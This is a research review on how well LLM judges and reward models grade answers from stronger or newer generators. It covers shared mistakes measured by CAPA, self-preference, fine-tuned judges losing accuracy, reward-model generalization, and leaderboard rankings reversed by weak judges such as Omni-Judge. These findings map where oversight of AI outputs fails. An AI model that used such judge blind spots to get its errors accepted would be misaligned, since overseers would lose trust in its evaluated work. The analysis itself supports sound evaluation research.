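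That rise partly follows from using the judge's own answer as the reference. A judge that only checks whether a response matches its own answer will be right whenever that answer is right. If that answer is wrong, the judge will reject every correct response and accept any response with the same mistake. The higher correlation therefore shows that the verdicts now depend on the judge's answer, but they can still become less accurate. On MMLU-Pro, the self-written reference improved judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

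Both papers can be right, because they measured different things. Tan and colleagues' prompt told the judge to write its own answer first, which is close to the condition in which Lin and colleagues also found a strong link between solving and judging. Tan and colleagues also compared models' average scores, and Lin and colleagues agree that better solvers tend to be better judges on average. The link is weak on individual questions when the judge grades without first committing to an answer, since it may know the answer and not use it.

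The *No Free Labels* results also concern individual questions, but leniency can't explain the pairwise results. Every pair had exactly one correct response, so a judge gained nothing by accepting every response.

### Recognizing a correction

Judging can also depend on whether the model could have fixed the response. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in good responses, for instance by reversing a condition in a program or leaving out a crucial detail. Qwen3-8B then tried to correct each response twice, once with simulated user feedback explaining the fix and once without. If only the attempt with feedback succeeded, a judge should prefer that one.

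Gemini 3 Flash, judging these pairs, preferred the corrected response 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% when it too needed the feedback. Qwen3-8B wrote all the responses, so a stronger generator can't explain the drop. Some errors may be harder to notice, which would make them harder both to fix and to judge. The 72.2% is based on at most 205 pairs, but it is well above chance, so a model can often recognize a correction it couldn't have made without feedback.

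A judge can also miss an error that it is able to recognize. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the original responses with versions containing planted errors, it chose the original at least 96% of the time for every type of error. Yet when it compared a successful correction with a failed one, both written by Gemini 3 Flash, it chose the successful one at a rate close to chance. Missing knowledge can't explain most of those failures, because the judge missed few of the planted errors in the first comparison. In that comparison, the two texts differed in little besides the error, so the difference between them showed the judge where to look. The attempted corrections also changed other things, and those made without feedback had relatively more style changes, which seem to have swayed the judge.

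A stronger judge helped with Qwen3-8B's corrections but not with Gemini 3 Flash's. Qwen3-8B was right on 67.6% of its own pairs, about 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Gemini 3 Flash's pairs, Flash did nearly as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A judge that doesn't know the answer may still reject a wrong response if it expects a different answer, but it is less likely to do so if it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how often models make the same mistakes, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement).

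Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement one would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. For multiple-choice questions with n options,

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), where expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, which are roughly their accuracies. The observed agreement is the chance that both models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

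Suppose a generator and a judge each answer 80 of 100 ten-option questions correctly. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, and on 5 of those 10 they choose the same wrong option. They therefore agree on 75 questions, compared with 64.4 expected by chance, which gives a CAPA of 0.30. If the judge accepts only responses that match its own answer, it accepts 70 of the generator's 80 correct answers (a TPR of 87.5%) and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones (a TNR of 75%). If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the TPR would be 80% and the TNR about 98%. Similar mistakes thus make the judge accept more of the generator's answers, both correct and wrong.

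Shared mistakes could be one reason judges reject so few of a strong generator's errors. They can also distort comparisons between generators, because a generator that shares more of the judge's mistakes will get a higher score than it deserves.

Goel and colleagues tested this with 9 judges and 39 generators on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. The generators answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers calculated accuracy and similarity from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges marked the free-text answers without a reference. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

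All nine judges gave higher scores to generators that were more similar to them. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the generators' accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. Similarity mattered more for the smaller judges. These are correlations, and nobody made a model less similar to the judge while keeping its ability the same. Models that resemble the judge may also write in a style it prefers.

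Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem, because models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues divided 130 openly available models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The similarity of their mistakes, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

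Wrong answer keys could explain some of this agreement, since good models tend to agree on the true answer and the benchmark counts that as a shared mistake. The formula also assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. A good model rules out the implausible options, so its remaining errors fall on the one or two plausible ones, and two good models will then agree more often than the formula predicts. This second kind of agreement would come from the questions rather than from similar training, but it is just as harmful in a judge, because the judge still accepts the wrong answer.

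Different mistakes are also useful when one model trains on another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, using 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they improved most on tasks where their mistakes had differed from the smaller model's. The smaller models were weaker only in size, because they had already trained on the tasks and started about four points more accurate than the larger ones.

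### Preferring one's own answer

A judge and the model it judges are most alike when they are the same model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rate their own texts above others that people consider equally good. The better a model was at recognizing its own text, the more it favored it. This made it seem that models favor their text because it is their own.

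A good model should often prefer its own answer, because that answer is often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified from harmful preference. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and they were mostly right to. But when their own answer was wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to choose it anyway, particularly on the mathematics set MATH500 and the general-knowledge set MMLU. So stronger models make fewer mistakes but are worse at noticing them. A weak judge has the same problem with a strong generator's errors, except that here one model plays both roles.

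Even this harmful preference may have little to do with the judge recognizing its own answers. A model that answers a question wrongly is probably unsure about it, and an unsure judge may choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this using verdicts on responses that the judge hadn't written. It repeated four well-known experiments and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though some evidence of real self-preference remained.

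Krumdick and colleagues' results fit this reading. The judges they tested wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models' responses, and the difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written the reference itself. A human-written reference reduced the difference. Hiding who wrote a response would not help much if the judge's main problem is that it doesn't know the answer.

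### Research without an answer key

Nobody can give the judge a correct answer when the question is whether a research idea is worth pursuing. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognized every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. When the prompt told it to be more aggressive, it recognized 55.6% of the unsound proposals and 74.4% of the sound ones. Balanced accuracy rose from 53% to 65%, so the prompt did more than make the judge stricter, but the judge still missed almost half of the unsound proposals.

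*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer models on proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, so the model may be barely better than guessing.

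*TASTE* measures how often a model agrees with researchers' preferences among proposals, and nobody knows yet which proposals would have worked. One reader on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark does not test what happens when a generator is stronger than its judge.

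## Trained judges and reward models on responses from newer generators

A fine-tuned judge, unlike a prompted one, has to learn from a fixed set of example responses, and the models that wrote them soon go out of date. Developers still fine-tune judges because a small trained judge can match a much larger prompted one.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, measured how well fine-tuned judges judge responses from newer generators. The first version of the paper covered only mathematics. The conference version, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, has the same mathematics results and adds the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro.

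### Judges trained on older models

Singh and colleagues split nine openly available generators into weak and strong groups by their pass rate on DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The four weak generators, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, solved 17–26% of the problems, while the five strong ones, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42–50%. The strong generators are mostly newer, so the weak group represents one year's models and the strong group the next year's.

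The judge compares two solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. As in JudgeBench, both come from the same generator, and the judge gets credit only if it picks the correct solution in both presentation orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

The judges' base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. No judge trained on solutions by its own base model. GPT-4o wrote verdicts with explanations for each pair, some right and some wrong, and each judge learned from these by one of three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the judge to imitate the right verdicts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to make the right verdict more probable relative to the wrong one. The third recipe does both at once.

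That makes nine combinations of base model and recipe. Singh and colleagues trained each one twice, once on 70,000 pairs from weak generators and once on 70,000 pairs from strong ones. They then tested every judge on new pairs from both groups. The two test sets use the same problems, so a lower score on the strong generators' solutions can't be due to harder problems.

Write J_weak for a judge trained on weak responses, J_strong for one trained on strong responses, and Acc_weak and Acc_strong for accuracy on the two test sets. The four measures are:

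- FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
- RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)
- BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
- CompatibilityShift = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong)

FutureProof measures how much an old judge's accuracy changes on responses from newer models, and RefreshAdvantage measures how much accuracy it would gain from retraining on those responses. BackCompatibility shows whether the retrained judge can replace the old one on old responses. CompatibilityShift compares the retrained judge's accuracy on old responses with its accuracy on new ones.

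Here are the scores of Mistral Small 24B, trained with DPO:

| Judge trained on | Accuracy on weak responses | Accuracy on strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weak responses | 68.56% | 65.36% |
| Strong responses | 66.30% | 69.73% |

Each judge does best on the kind of response it trained on. FutureProof is 65.36 − 68.56, or −3.2 points. RefreshAdvantage is +4.4, BackCompatibility is −2.3 and CompatibilityShift is −3.4.

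The other judges varied a good deal around this:

| Measure | Mathematics, 9 judges: range | Average | MMLU-Pro, 6 judges: range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 | −1.8 to −0.1 | −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | +0.3 to +7.6 | +4.1 | +1.3 to +4.4 | +2.7 |
| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to +2.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 | +0.7 |
| CompatibilityShift | −3.4 to +1.9 | −1.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 | −1.0 |

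Every judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, and retraining on strong responses helped every time. Retraining did little harm to scores on weak responses, and on MMLU-Pro it usually raised them. With 2,500 test pairs, the difference between two scores is uncertain by two or three points, so the smallest effects could be noise, but noise is much less likely to explain why all fifteen judges' scores changed in the same direction.

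These losses are modest. A judge that falls from 68.6% to 65.4% is still useful, and the decline is much smaller than the drop in true negative rate from 68% to 17% that Zhou and colleagues found. But a pairwise judge always chooses between two solutions, one of which is correct, so it can't fail by accepting everything.

### Unfamiliar or harder?

A judge trained on weak responses might do worse on strong ones because they differ from its training data. It might also do worse because strong generators make mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot.

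Even before any training as judges on weak responses, the base models did worse on the strong generators' solutions, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. They lost 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the judges trained on weak responses. The whole drop could therefore be because the strong generators' mistakes are harder to detect.

By contrast, eight of the nine judges trained on strong responses scored higher on strong responses than on weak ones. If strong responses were simply harder to judge, these judges should have scored lower on them too.

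A rough calculation can separate the effect of unfamiliar responses from that of harder material. It assumes that moving from weak to strong responses changes any judge's accuracy by h points, and that judging a familiar kind of response adds f points. A weak-trained judge then changes by h − f when it moves to strong responses, and a strong-trained judge changes by h + f. In mathematics, the average changes are −3.6 and +1.6, so f = 2.6 and h = −1.0. By this estimate, unfamiliarity accounts for roughly 2.6 points of the weak-trained judge's 3.6-point drop, and harder material accounts for the other point.

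The calculation assumes that h is the same for every trained judge, and the base models' scores suggest that h is much larger than one point. But those scores are weak evidence, because they were only 28–41%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and many of the failures may come from the models changing their verdict when the order changes. Training could also teach a judge to check solutions more carefully, which would reduce h. Unfamiliarity probably explains a good part of the drop, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

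The drop doesn't seem to require a capability gap between judge and generator. Mistral Small 24B solves 42% of the problems itself, about as many as the weakest of the strong generators. It still lost an average of 3.4 points across the three recipes when trained on weak responses. The judges built on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, which solve only 23% and 26% of the problems, lost 4.3 and 3.0 points.

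### Updating an old judge

Retraining a judge from its base model for every new generation of generators is expensive. A cheaper option is to take the old judge and train it a little more on new responses. Singh and colleagues tried this with the DPO judges in mathematics, adding one pass through the strong responses after three passes through the weak ones. These are the accuracies on strong responses:

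| Base model | Old judge | Old judge, updated | Retrained from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Judges retrained from the base model are still about 4 points more accurate than old judges given this update, and for two of the three models the update hardly changed accuracy. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the update largely removes the benefit of retraining from the base model.

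The update did make the judges' accuracy more even across weak and strong responses. For the Ministral judge, the gap shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4, but only because the judge became less accurate on weak responses.

The updated judges had only one pass through the strong responses, while the retrained judges had three, so a longer update might close the gap. Results also depend on β, the DPO parameter that controls how strongly training holds a model to its starting point. When Singh and colleagues lowered β from 1.0 to 0.1, the updated Ministral and Mistral judges did worse on strong responses than the old judges they started from.

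### New questions

New generators usually arrive with new test questions. To measure how unfamiliar questions affect accuracy, Singh and colleagues tested judges on new solutions to problems from their training set and on problems they had never seen. In mathematics, 17 of 18 judges did worse on the unseen problems. The average drop was about 5 points, larger than the drop from judging stronger generators. Mistral Small 24B, trained on strong responses with the combined recipe, had the largest drop, from 81.3% on familiar problems to 71.1% on new ones.

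The unseen problems weren't much harder in themselves, since Mistral Small 24B did about equally well on both sets before it was trained as a judge. The trained judge has probably memorized some of the answers, so that it grades familiar problems almost as if it had been given a reference answer. That would fit the larger losses of the largest model, which can memorize more. If so, a trained judge's score on familiar questions is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

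### Reward models on another dataset's preferences

A reward model outputs only a score, whereas the judges above write out a verdict. Researchers have mostly tested how well a reward model generalizes by moving it from one preference dataset to another.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that had learned from a weaker model. They trained a small reward model on half of a dataset, using the dataset's own labels. The small model then labeled the other half, and a larger model learned from those labels. This imitates a future in which the people or models supplying the labels are less capable than the model learning from them. The larger model is the judge, and the strength of the generators doesn't vary.

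In one case, Llama 3.2 1B labeled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset to train Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model ordered 75.7% of new HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the 1B model. On Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, the larger model ordered only 54.4% correctly.

The weak labels or the change of dataset could have caused the low score. To separate the two, Le and colleagues trained the same 8B model on each dataset's own labels. It scored 61.0% on the Anthropic pairs when trained on HelpSteer3 and 72.6% when trained on the Anthropic data. So the change of dataset accounts for nearly 12 points of the 18-point gap between 54.4% and 72.6%, and the weak labels account for the rest.

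In general, with S for the training dataset and T for the test dataset,

total gap = [model trained on T's labels − model trained on S's labels] + [model trained on S's labels − model trained on weak labels],

where each term is an accuracy on T. Averaged over all the dataset pairs and two model families, the change of dataset cost 5.2 points and the weak labels cost 1.2. Better labels on the old dataset would therefore have recovered less than a fifth of the loss.

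The plainly trained Llama students beat their teachers by an average of 2.6 points on the dataset they trained on and 2.8 points on the others. Their gains on the other datasets were hard to predict, ranging from nothing to 5.8 points. The paper's title suggests that gains on one dataset fail to carry over to others, which is true of some student-teacher pairs. The larger problem was that students and teachers both did poorly on unfamiliar data.

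Le and colleagues propose a remedy called ANCHOR. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ · (average squared distance between the model's internal representations of the responses and those of an untrained copy).

ANCHOR is based on the idea that the original model already has features useful for judging text in general, and that training on one dataset can overwrite them. In the HelpSteer3 example, ANCHOR raised accuracy on the Anthropic pairs from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same accuracy as training on HelpSteer3's own labels achieves. Training took about 14% longer.

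Weak labels caused an average loss of 1.2 points across all settings, which ANCHOR cut to 0.2. ANCHOR can't do much about the loss from changing datasets, which remains even with the original labels. For the Qwen3 models trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR scored 56.8% on the Anthropic pairs, below the small teacher and the plainly trained student, which both scored 59.4%.

Some of the apparent errors here may be disagreements between datasets. People chose the better response in the Anthropic data, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. The preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A reward model that has learned the standard used in HelpSteer3 may be applying it consistently to responses that were judged by a different standard.

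### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues use connectivity and margin to explain why some datasets prepare a reward model for a given target dataset better than others do.

Suppose the training data compare response A with B and C with D, but no comparison connects the two pairs. One reward model scores A and C at 1 and B and D at 0. A second also scores A at 1 and B at 0, but scores C at 11 and D at 10. Both models predict the training comparisons equally well, because the predictions depend only on the score difference within each pair, which is 1 in every case. But the first model rates A and C as equal, while the second predicts with near certainty that C is better. The training data can't show which model is right. Comparing A with D would help to decide, because the first model scores A higher and the second scores D higher.

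Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity by looking for the worst such disagreement. For any two scoring functions f and g that the network could learn, they calculate

(average squared difference between f's and g's score gaps on the training comparisons) / (variance of f − g over the test responses),

and connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. In the example it is zero, because the two models agree on every training comparison and disagree about the test. A low value means that training could leave the reward model badly wrong about the test responses without any sign of it in the training loss.

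The *margin* of a pair of responses is the difference between their true scores. A reward model still ranks the two responses correctly if its estimate of that difference is off by less than the margin. A 3-point error in the estimate can't reverse the order of responses with true scores of 5 and 1, but it could if the scores were 5 and 4.

Together these give a lower limit on accuracy. For any threshold k,

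accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D · C / (k² · connectivity),

where D is a constant, and C grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks with the amount of data. High connectivity makes the subtracted term small. Large margins allow a high k, which also makes it small.

This helps explain why the collection of Reddit comparisons produced a less accurate reward model than UltraFeedback's training data, despite its higher connectivity. The Reddit collection's average margin was 8.8, the smallest of the four, compared with 11.3 for UltraFeedback. The two safety-weighted collections had margins of over 10 but low connectivity. These margins are based on learned scores because the true scores are unknown, and another reward model supplied the test labels. With only four datasets, the comparison illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

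In simulations with known true scores, Pukdee and colleagues found that low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped when margins were already large but made little difference when they were small.

None of these experiments varied the strength of the generator, but the two factors suggest separate ways a newer generator could cause problems. If its responses differ from those in the training data, connectivity falls, and adding comparisons that include the new responses should help. If its responses are all about equally good, margins shrink, and the responses will be hard to order even for a reward model trained on them.

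### Explicit and implicit reward models

Two reward models can learn from the same comparisons and still respond differently to a change, depending on how they compute the score. An *explicit* reward model has an extra layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a number. DPO doesn't need this layer, because it trains a language model directly on chosen and rejected responses. The resulting model can still score a response y to a prompt x, by comparing how probable y has become with how probable it was before training:

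r(x, y) = β · ln(probability of y after training / probability of y before training).

If training made a response 20 times more probable, its score is β · ln 20, or about 3β. This is an *implicit* reward model, which is convenient because a developer who has trained a generator with DPO gets a judge without further training.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally good, and the explicit model was ahead in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, it was ahead in over 90%. For example, when Gemma 2B was trained on Anthropic's preference data, both versions scored 70.8% on that data, but on five other datasets the explicit version averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%. Across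 the settings, the implicit models trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most.

In one test, Lin, Seto and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The implicit model again did worse than the explicit one.

An implicit reward model gives a correct answer a high score by making it more probable, but it can do this without learning to solve the problem. Its weakness therefore can't be explained by saying that it has to learn to solve problems while an explicit model only has to check answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A small implicit reward model told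 valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but never produced a valid route.

A model can do this because the score depends on how much an answer's probability has grown, not on how high it is. An answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a high score, but the model will still almost never write it.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to a dependence on wording. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities of the specific words in a response. If training makes "large" more probable at some point in a sentence, it may make "big" less probable there, because the two words are alternatives for the same position. Training can therefore raise the score of a good response while lowering the score of its paraphrase. An explicit reward model computes its score from its internal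 representation of the response, which tends to be similar for texts that mean the same thing.

Their experiments with six language models fit this account. Explicit models usually did better when the test responses were paraphrases or translations of familiar ones. Implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and programming, which were new subjects for both kinds. A reward model can therefore do well under one kind of shift and fail under another, so testing it on paraphrases won't show how it performs on a new subject.

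The gap between explicit and implicit reward models still appears in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which tests whether a reward model can tell which style of answer a prompt calls for, such as a terse legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family chose the better of two responses 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for an implicit one of the same size and family. Even the best of 24 reward models picked the right response out of four only 49.3% of the time. Seven frontier models wrote the responses, but the benchmark varies the style of the responses, not the strength of the generator.

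### Benchmarks and the policy's own family

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a leaderboard for comparing reward models. It uses 1,865 prompts, most of them written by people and not used in any earlier benchmark. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

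Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, led the list with 84.1%, while the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%. The small model was well ahead at spotting unsafe or off-topic responses, but in mathematics it scored 77.6% to Gemini's 89.8%. Training seems to have made the small model better at judging what people want from a response, but it didn't make up for Gemini's greater ability at mathematics.

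One part of the benchmark checks margins directly. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model should score them all about the same and well above any wrong one. If it scores "red" far above "green", training on its scores will teach the policy to always answer "red".

Malik and colleagues also used reward models to select responses and to train policies. Reward models with high benchmark scores tended to do well in best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks the best of several sampled responses. But in reinforcement learning, a policy trained with a reward model from a different model family could turn out much worse, even if the reward model had done well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection.

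A plausible reason is that the responses are unfamiliar, since a reward model built on the policy's own base model starts out closer to the way the policy writes. Best-of-N selection is also easier for the reward model because the generator stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing, which can make the reward model less accurate.

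## Ranking models that outperform the judge

A leaderboard only has to put models in the right order, so its judge can make many mistakes as long as it makes them at the same rate on every model. The rates often differ, though, because judges miss more of a strong model's errors and favor models whose mistakes resemble the judges' own.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose an older model solves 70% of the problems and a newer one solves 80%. The judge rejects 70% of the wrong answers from both. It accepts 95% of the older model's correct answers but only 85% of the newer model's, perhaps because the newer model writes its answers in a form the judge doesn't recognize. (All these rates are invented.)

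| Model | Truly correct | TPR | TNR | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 70% | 95% | 70% | 66.5% | 9% | 75.5% |
| Newer | 80% | 85% | 70% | 68% | 6% | 74% |

The newer model's ten-point lead has become a 1.5-point deficit. Adding test problems only makes the estimate of this wrong gap more precise.

A low TNR on the stronger model has the opposite effect. If the judge accepted 95% of both models' correct answers but rejected only 20% of the newer model's wrong ones, the newer model would score 92%, and its lead would grow from 10 points to 16.5. So the fall in TNR that Zhou and colleagues measured would by itself inflate strong models' scores. The judge can reverse a ranking only if it rejects the stronger model's correct answers more often or is more lenient with the weaker model.

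A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own can rank better models below worse ones. Suppose the judge gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and every model under test gets those 70 right and some others too. A model with 80 right answers agrees with the judge on the shared 70 and on the 20 that both get wrong, so it scores 90. A model with 90 right answers shares only 10 wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 80. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the ranking always reverses completely under these conditions.

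Real models get some questions wrong that the judge gets right, so the damage is usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues replaced the answer key of the multiple-choice test MMLU with the answers of Llama 3 70B, 79% of which are correct. This changed the order of the ten leading models of July 2024 a great deal, but the order hardly changed with an artificial key that was only 60% correct and had random errors. A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its rankings are right.

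The same applies to agreement rates like the 85% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023. A judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of each model's responses could still score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Without knowing more about the judge's errors, we can only be sure of the order of two models if their scores differ by more than 30 points.

### A benchmark whose judge had the answers

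In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found that model rankings changed on Omni-MATH, a widely used mathematics benchmark. The benchmark has 4,428 olympiad-level problems and its own judge, Omni-Judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. When the benchmark came out, Omni-Judge ranked models in the same order as GPT-4o did, according to *Omni-MATH* (2024).

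A mathematician on Ballon and colleagues' team reviewed every problem twice, edited 647 of them, and excluded 247 that lacked a figure, asked for a proof or an estimate, or were otherwise unsuitable. Five newer models then answered the remaining 4,181, and both Omni-Judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini graded the answers. The last column gives Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's on the hardest quarter of the problems.

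| Generator | Graded by GPT-5 mini | Graded by Omni-Judge | Difference on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −12.0 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +3.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −9.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −6.7 points |

Gemini leads Kimi by three points under one judge and trails it by more than three under the other. Each score is uncertain by about one point, so chance doesn't explain the reversal.

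To find out which judge was wrong, two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem or the reference answer was faulty. Excluding errors caused by these faults, the mathematicians counted 84 mistakes by the judges, and Omni-Judge made 81 of them (96.4%).

In 75 cases, Omni-Judge misjudged whether the answer was equivalent to the reference. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the reference was written as 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number. The 96.4% is a share of disagreements, not Omni-Judge's error rate. The two judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, and nobody checked those for shared mistakes.

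Both judges had the reference answers, so neither had to solve the problems. But they still had to recognize when an answer was equivalent to the reference but written in a different form, which gets harder as the mathematics gets harder. In one problem, the reference answer was a sum of n terms, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Two mathematicians, with help from several models, had to prove that these are equal.

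A strong generator can also be right when the reference answer is wrong. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 described them all, but GPT-5 mini marked GPT-5's answer wrong because its instructions were to trust the reference. Eleven of the 100 checked cases had a wrong or incomplete reference.

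The paper's title attributes the problem to a judge less capable than the models, and Omni-Judge is certainly less capable than they are. But Omni-Judge was also trained on answers from 2024 models, so unfamiliar ways of writing answers may be part of the problem, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

Changing the judge doesn't always change how models rank. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), three models worked under several judges on problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Gemini 3 Flash came first under every judge, although its score ranged from 59.6% to 69.2%. A model with a large lead can stay first despite judging errors that would reorder closely matched models.

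### Correcting the judge with a few gold labels

If experts grade some of a model's responses, a developer can measure how far off the judge is and correct its score. The simplest version of this *debiasing* is

estimated accuracy = judge's average score on many unlabeled responses + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labeled responses.

Suppose the judge accepts 74% of 50,000 responses from the newer model above. Experts grade another 1,000 responses and find 795 correct, while the judge accepts 735 of the same 1,000. The judge's acceptance rate is 6 points too low on the labeled responses, so we add 6 points to 74% and estimate the model's accuracy at 80%.

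This is right on average however bad the judge is. The judge's quality determines how many labels it saves. If its verdicts nearly always match the truth, the correction hardly varies from one sample to the next, and a few labels are enough. If they have little to do with the truth, the correction is noisier than the experts' grades alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives a bad judge less weight. With the best weight and unlimited judged responses, n labels are worth

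n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the true score (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and the judge's score.

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better than this with right-or-wrong scores. They also proved that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the generator's answers. An evaluation that needs 1,000 labels without a judge therefore needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge grades millions of responses.

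### Why the limit is a factor of two

The proof holds fixed the generator's accuracy b and the share of the judge's verdicts that are right, then finds the split of the judge's mistakes between correct and wrong responses that maximizes ρ². Calculus shows that the maximum occurs where TNR is either 0 or 1. When TNR is 0, ρ² is at most 1/9.

With a TNR of 1, the judge catches every wrong response, and all its mistakes are rejections of correct ones. Since it makes at least as many mistakes as the generator, at least half of the responses it rejects are correct. The best case is exactly half, which gives

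ρ² = (2b − 1) / (2b).

This approaches 1/2 as the generator's accuracy approaches 100%, but never reaches it.

For a generator that is right 90% of the time, here are three invented judges whose verdicts are also right 90% of the time:

| Judge | TPR | TNR | ρ² | What 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 88.9% | 100% | 0.44 | 1,800 labels |
| Mixed | 95% | 45% | 0.18 | 1,213 labels |
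| Lenient | 98% | 18% | 0.07 | 1,071 labels |

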